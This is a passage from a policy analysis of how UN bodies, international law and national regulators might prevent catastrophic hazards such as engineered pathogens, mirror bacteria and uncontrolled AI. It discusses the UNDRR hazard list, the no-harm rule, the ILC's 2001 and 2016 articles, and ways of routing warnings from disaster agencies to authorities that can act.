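| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspect civil nuclear sites for signs of diversion to weapons | Cannot close a site |
| UN Security Council | Impose binding measures on a country | Any of the five permanent members can veto them |
| National regulator | License, inspect, fine or close, if the law allows | Stops at the border |

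The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors of its own, so it relies on the Security Council to investigate complaints. Sundaram and Mani describe the only formal complaint so far, which Russia made against Ukraine and the United States in 2022. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. If another country had asked for an investigation of Russian laboratories, Russia could have vetoed it.

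### Two UN studies of extreme risk

UNDRR has published two studies of the hazards that its usual tools are least suited to. One, *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, focuses on biotechnology and AI. It argues that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits but no longer are, and that governance is struggling to keep up. It also places existential risk and technological hazards within the scope of the Sendai Framework, which gives UNDRR a reason to study dangerous technologies but no power over the people developing them.

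For the 2023 briefing note, Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of the 302 hazards then on the UN's list could escalate into a global catastrophe. They used 254 responses and picked the ten hazards with the most agreement:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
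- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also said the list was missing climate change and AI, which the briefing treats as drivers that can create or worsen other hazards.

The selection is weaker evidence than the number of responses suggests. Each expert judged only some of the hazards, and a hazard needed only five answers to qualify. Armed conflict scored 100 per cent because all 26 people who gave an opinion on it thought it could escalate, while flash floods scored 49 per cent because 38 of 77 did. If experts were evenly split on all 302 hazards and five answered about each, about nine hazards would get unanimous agreement by chance. Algal blooms can ruin fisheries and poison people, but it is hard to see how they could kill a tenth of humanity.

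Even so, most of the ten hazards come wholly or largely from human activity, and only the volcanic gases are entirely beyond human control. The list includes armed conflict, although the Sendai Framework doesn't cover it.

Stauffer and colleagues make eight recommendations in the briefing, four on research and four on governance. They favour prevention in general terms and propose looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing, but they do not identify any activity that governments should license or prohibit. They think central parts of government will probably have to handle risks on this scale, because disaster agencies already have enough to do.

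### Is AI on the UN hazard list?

Governments use the hazard list to decide what to assess. The Maldives, for example, used it when preparing its disaster strategy for 2024–2030. UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC) revised the list in 2025. A preliminary count in May was 282 hazards, but UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) gives the final number as 281.

UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) does not include AI among the additions it describes. The technological section gained an entry on tunnel failure and four on cyber threats, such as denial-of-service attacks. The entry on internet-connected devices, one of the ten in the 2023 survey, disappeared in the same reorganisation.

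AI would fit awkwardly under the rules for the original list. A hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable place and time, and have both proactive and reactive measures available. The compilers left out underlying drivers such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few distinct hazards. Read strictly, the requirement for reactive measures would also exclude hazards that have no adequate response, which are the ones that most need prevention at the source. Mirror bacteria would be among them if the scientists who warned about them are right.

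The revision also merged hazards that have the same effects but different causes. Earthquakes caused by gas fields or reservoirs used to have their own entry and now share one with natural earthquakes. This suits rescue teams, for whom a collapsed house is the same whatever caused the earthquake, but it is less helpful for preventing earthquakes in Groningen, where a company operated the gas wells and a minister could limit production.

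The new numbering system leaves room for more entries, and UNDRR and ISC recommend looking harder for emerging hazards in future reviews. An entry on AI systems that escape human control would be worth adding, mainly to prompt governments to consider the risk. They already get similar prompts elsewhere. For example, the *UN Global Risk Report*, which uses data from 2024, includes both biorisks and "AI and frontier tech".

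### The duty not to harm other countries

International lawyers have a separate tradition of prevention that starts with the hazardous activity. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It also set operating limits for the smelter that varied with the weather.

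Lawyers call the principle the no-harm rule. It requires due diligence, meaning care in proportion to the danger. A government that regulated a laboratory properly would not break the rule merely because a virus escaped, but one that ignored obvious dangers might.

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, worked out what such care involves in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They apply to lawful activities that risk significant physical harm in another country, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission decided against listing the activities because new technology would soon make any list out of date. Under the articles, the country where the activity takes place should:

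- require permission before the activity starts or changes substantially
- assess the possible harm abroad before giving permission
- notify countries likely to be affected and give them up to six months to respond before deciding
- consult them, if they ask, on how to prevent the harm

Under the articles, if consultations with other countries fail, the host country may go ahead without their consent as long as it takes their interests into account. The General Assembly has commended the articles to governments, but they are not a treaty. International courts still treat due diligence and the assessment of serious cross-border risks as duties binding on every country. The more detailed steps, such as the six-month wait, have a weaker legal basis.

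In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion. It said governments must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, meet a stringent standard of care, and regulate private companies. The Court added that a country may act unlawfully if it fails to protect the climate from emissions, including by licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels. A country that breaks its obligations may have to end the breach and, in some cases, pay compensation.

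The opinion is not binding, but national courts and governments will find it hard to ignore. Its reasoning would be easy to extend to mirror bacteria, which could damage ecosystems in many countries. Extending it to AI would be harder, because the judges could rely on climate reports whose summaries governments had approved line by line, whereas experts still disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control. Compensation, the law's usual remedy, would be of little use after a global catastrophe, so the duties that apply before an activity starts matter most.

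### Protecting people in disasters

The same Commission took a different approach in its 2016 articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters, most of which deal with what happens after a disaster. The affected country must protect people on its territory and seek outside help if the disaster clearly exceeds its capacity. Other countries may offer help but need its consent to provide it.

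Article 9 is the exception, requiring each country to reduce the risk of disasters through appropriate measures, including laws and regulations, "to prevent, mitigate, and prepare for disasters". Since the articles cover human-made disasters too, "prevent" could include closing a dangerous laboratory. But the measures it then lists are risk assessments, information about risks and past losses, and early warning systems, with no mention of permits.

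The 2016 articles may become binding before the 2001 articles. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided that governments should conclude a treaty on the protection of persons in disasters by the end of 2027, with the 2016 articles as the basis for the talks. The table shows what a country would have to do to follow each set in full.

| | Country with a laboratory that enhances viruses | Country with a frontier AI developer |
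|---|---|---|
| 2001 articles | Require a permit for each risky project, whoever pays for it, and notify countries that an escape could reach | Do the same for a model that could cause physical harm abroad |
| 2016 articles | Assess the risk, watch for outbreaks and accept a duty to seek help if overwhelmed | Assess the risk, prepare warnings and plan for failures of essential services |

In regulating laboratories, the United States would fall short of the 2001 articles, because its 2026 ban and review system do not cover privately funded research. The three main AI laws would also fall short of the articles, because these laws do not require permits. A government could reply that its developers' models pose no significant risk of physical harm abroad. The articles also do not cover purely economic or political harm, such as a market crash or propaganda.

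Notification would need a new procedure. The people at risk from the Trail smelter lived in a single valley, but a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system could affect every country. A host government cannot usefully consult nearly two hundred others about each experiment. It could instead notify an international body that reviewed the riskiest cases, but no such body exists for biotechnology or AI.

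### Giving disaster agencies more power

One proposal is to widen the disaster agencies' mandate. IRDR (2026), an international research programme on disaster risk, expects governments to begin negotiating a successor to the Sendai Framework in 2027. Governments could use the talks to set targets for hazards as well as for losses. Disaster agencies already compare many hazards. They also have no income from the activities they would control, unlike the Dutch economics ministry, which had income from gas extraction in Groningen.

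They would be starting almost from scratch, though. Few of them employ virologists or machine-learning researchers, and they would duplicate the work of existing inspectors at chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The successor framework will need broad political consensus, as IRDR points out, so countries with large AI or biotechnology industries could weaken it. If it were non-binding, like the present one, it would give nobody the power to close anything. Norway's directorate can inspect chemical plants because a national law authorizes it to and because it took over staff who already did similar work.

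Prevention also gets little money. According to the United Nations, only 0.5 per cent of development aid goes to preventing and preparing for disasters, and most disaster finance is for emergency response. An agency responding to a flood is unlikely to spare staff to prevent a laboratory accident that may never happen.

A smaller, more useful change would be to have each country report, under the successor framework, which authority, if any, can stop each kind of dangerous activity on its territory. This would need no new inspectors, since countries already report to UNDRR, and blank answers would show where no authority had that power.

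### Leaving control to specialised regulators

Specialised regulators arguably have the most expertise and power to prevent hazards at their source. The Seveso rules on chemical plants and the Montreal Protocol both relied on people who understood the industries involved and could restrict them.

But regulators exist only where legislators have created them. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2020 survey by Kemp and Rhodes, who found that international law covers several potentially catastrophic hazards, usually inadequately and often without clear means of enforcement. The causes and weaknesses that several hazards share get even less attention. A 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos distinguished seven kinds of proposed international institution for AI, from scientific panels to enforcement bodies. Governments have not yet created a worldwide body that can enforce limits on AI.

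Some risks also get missed because each regulator sees only part of them. If somebody used an AI model to design a pathogen and ordered the DNA from abroad, an AI regulator might see only the model, a biosafety committee only the laboratory and a customs office only the parcel. Adding more regulators would not help unless they shared what they knew.

A specialist agency may also be too close to the field it oversees. The US National Institutes of Health both funds biological research and writes safety rules for it. Its scientists know the work well, but they have a professional interest in seeing the work continue.

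### Identifying risks and handing them over

The remaining option is for disaster agencies to identify dangerous activities and refer them to an authority that can act. American law already provides for the first step. A 2022 act requires the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to organise a study of the catastrophic and existential risks the world faces over the next 30 years (RAND, 2024). RAND carried out the study, which covered AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The results are meant to inform disaster planning, so regulators do not have to act on them.

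When astronomers put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth above 1 per cent, the figure crossed an agreed threshold. The International Asteroid Warning Network shared information with governments and organised more observations, which by April 2025 had ruled out a collision. A separate group of space agencies considers how to deflect an asteroid if necessary. The arrangement works partly because astronomers can calculate an orbit and no company profits from asteroids. Nobody can yet estimate the danger from an AI model as reliably.

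Nuclear power in the United States is a closer precedent. FEMA reviews emergency plans for the area around a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers its findings when deciding whether to license the reactor. Evacuation planning can therefore affect whether the hazard exists. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially, largely because local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, arguing that people could not leave the island in time.

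Warnings achieve much less when nobody has to respond. In January 2013, the Dutch mines regulator advised cutting gas production, but production rose that year. A warning therefore needs to go to a named recipient who has the power to stop the activity and must reply publicly by a deadline. The recipient could still reject the advice, but would have to explain why.

This arrangement would duplicate some assessments, a modest drawback, but would leave technical decisions to specialists. It is the most promising of the three where a capable regulator exists, as for chemical plants and federally funded laboratories. In most countries, a disaster agency with a warning about an AI model would have no regulator to send it to. Until legislators create one, the prime minister's or president's office would have to receive such warnings. Stauffer and colleagues would place responsibility at roughly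 that level anyway. That office can bring ministries together and propose emergency laws, but it also hears from the companies and ministries that want the work to continue.
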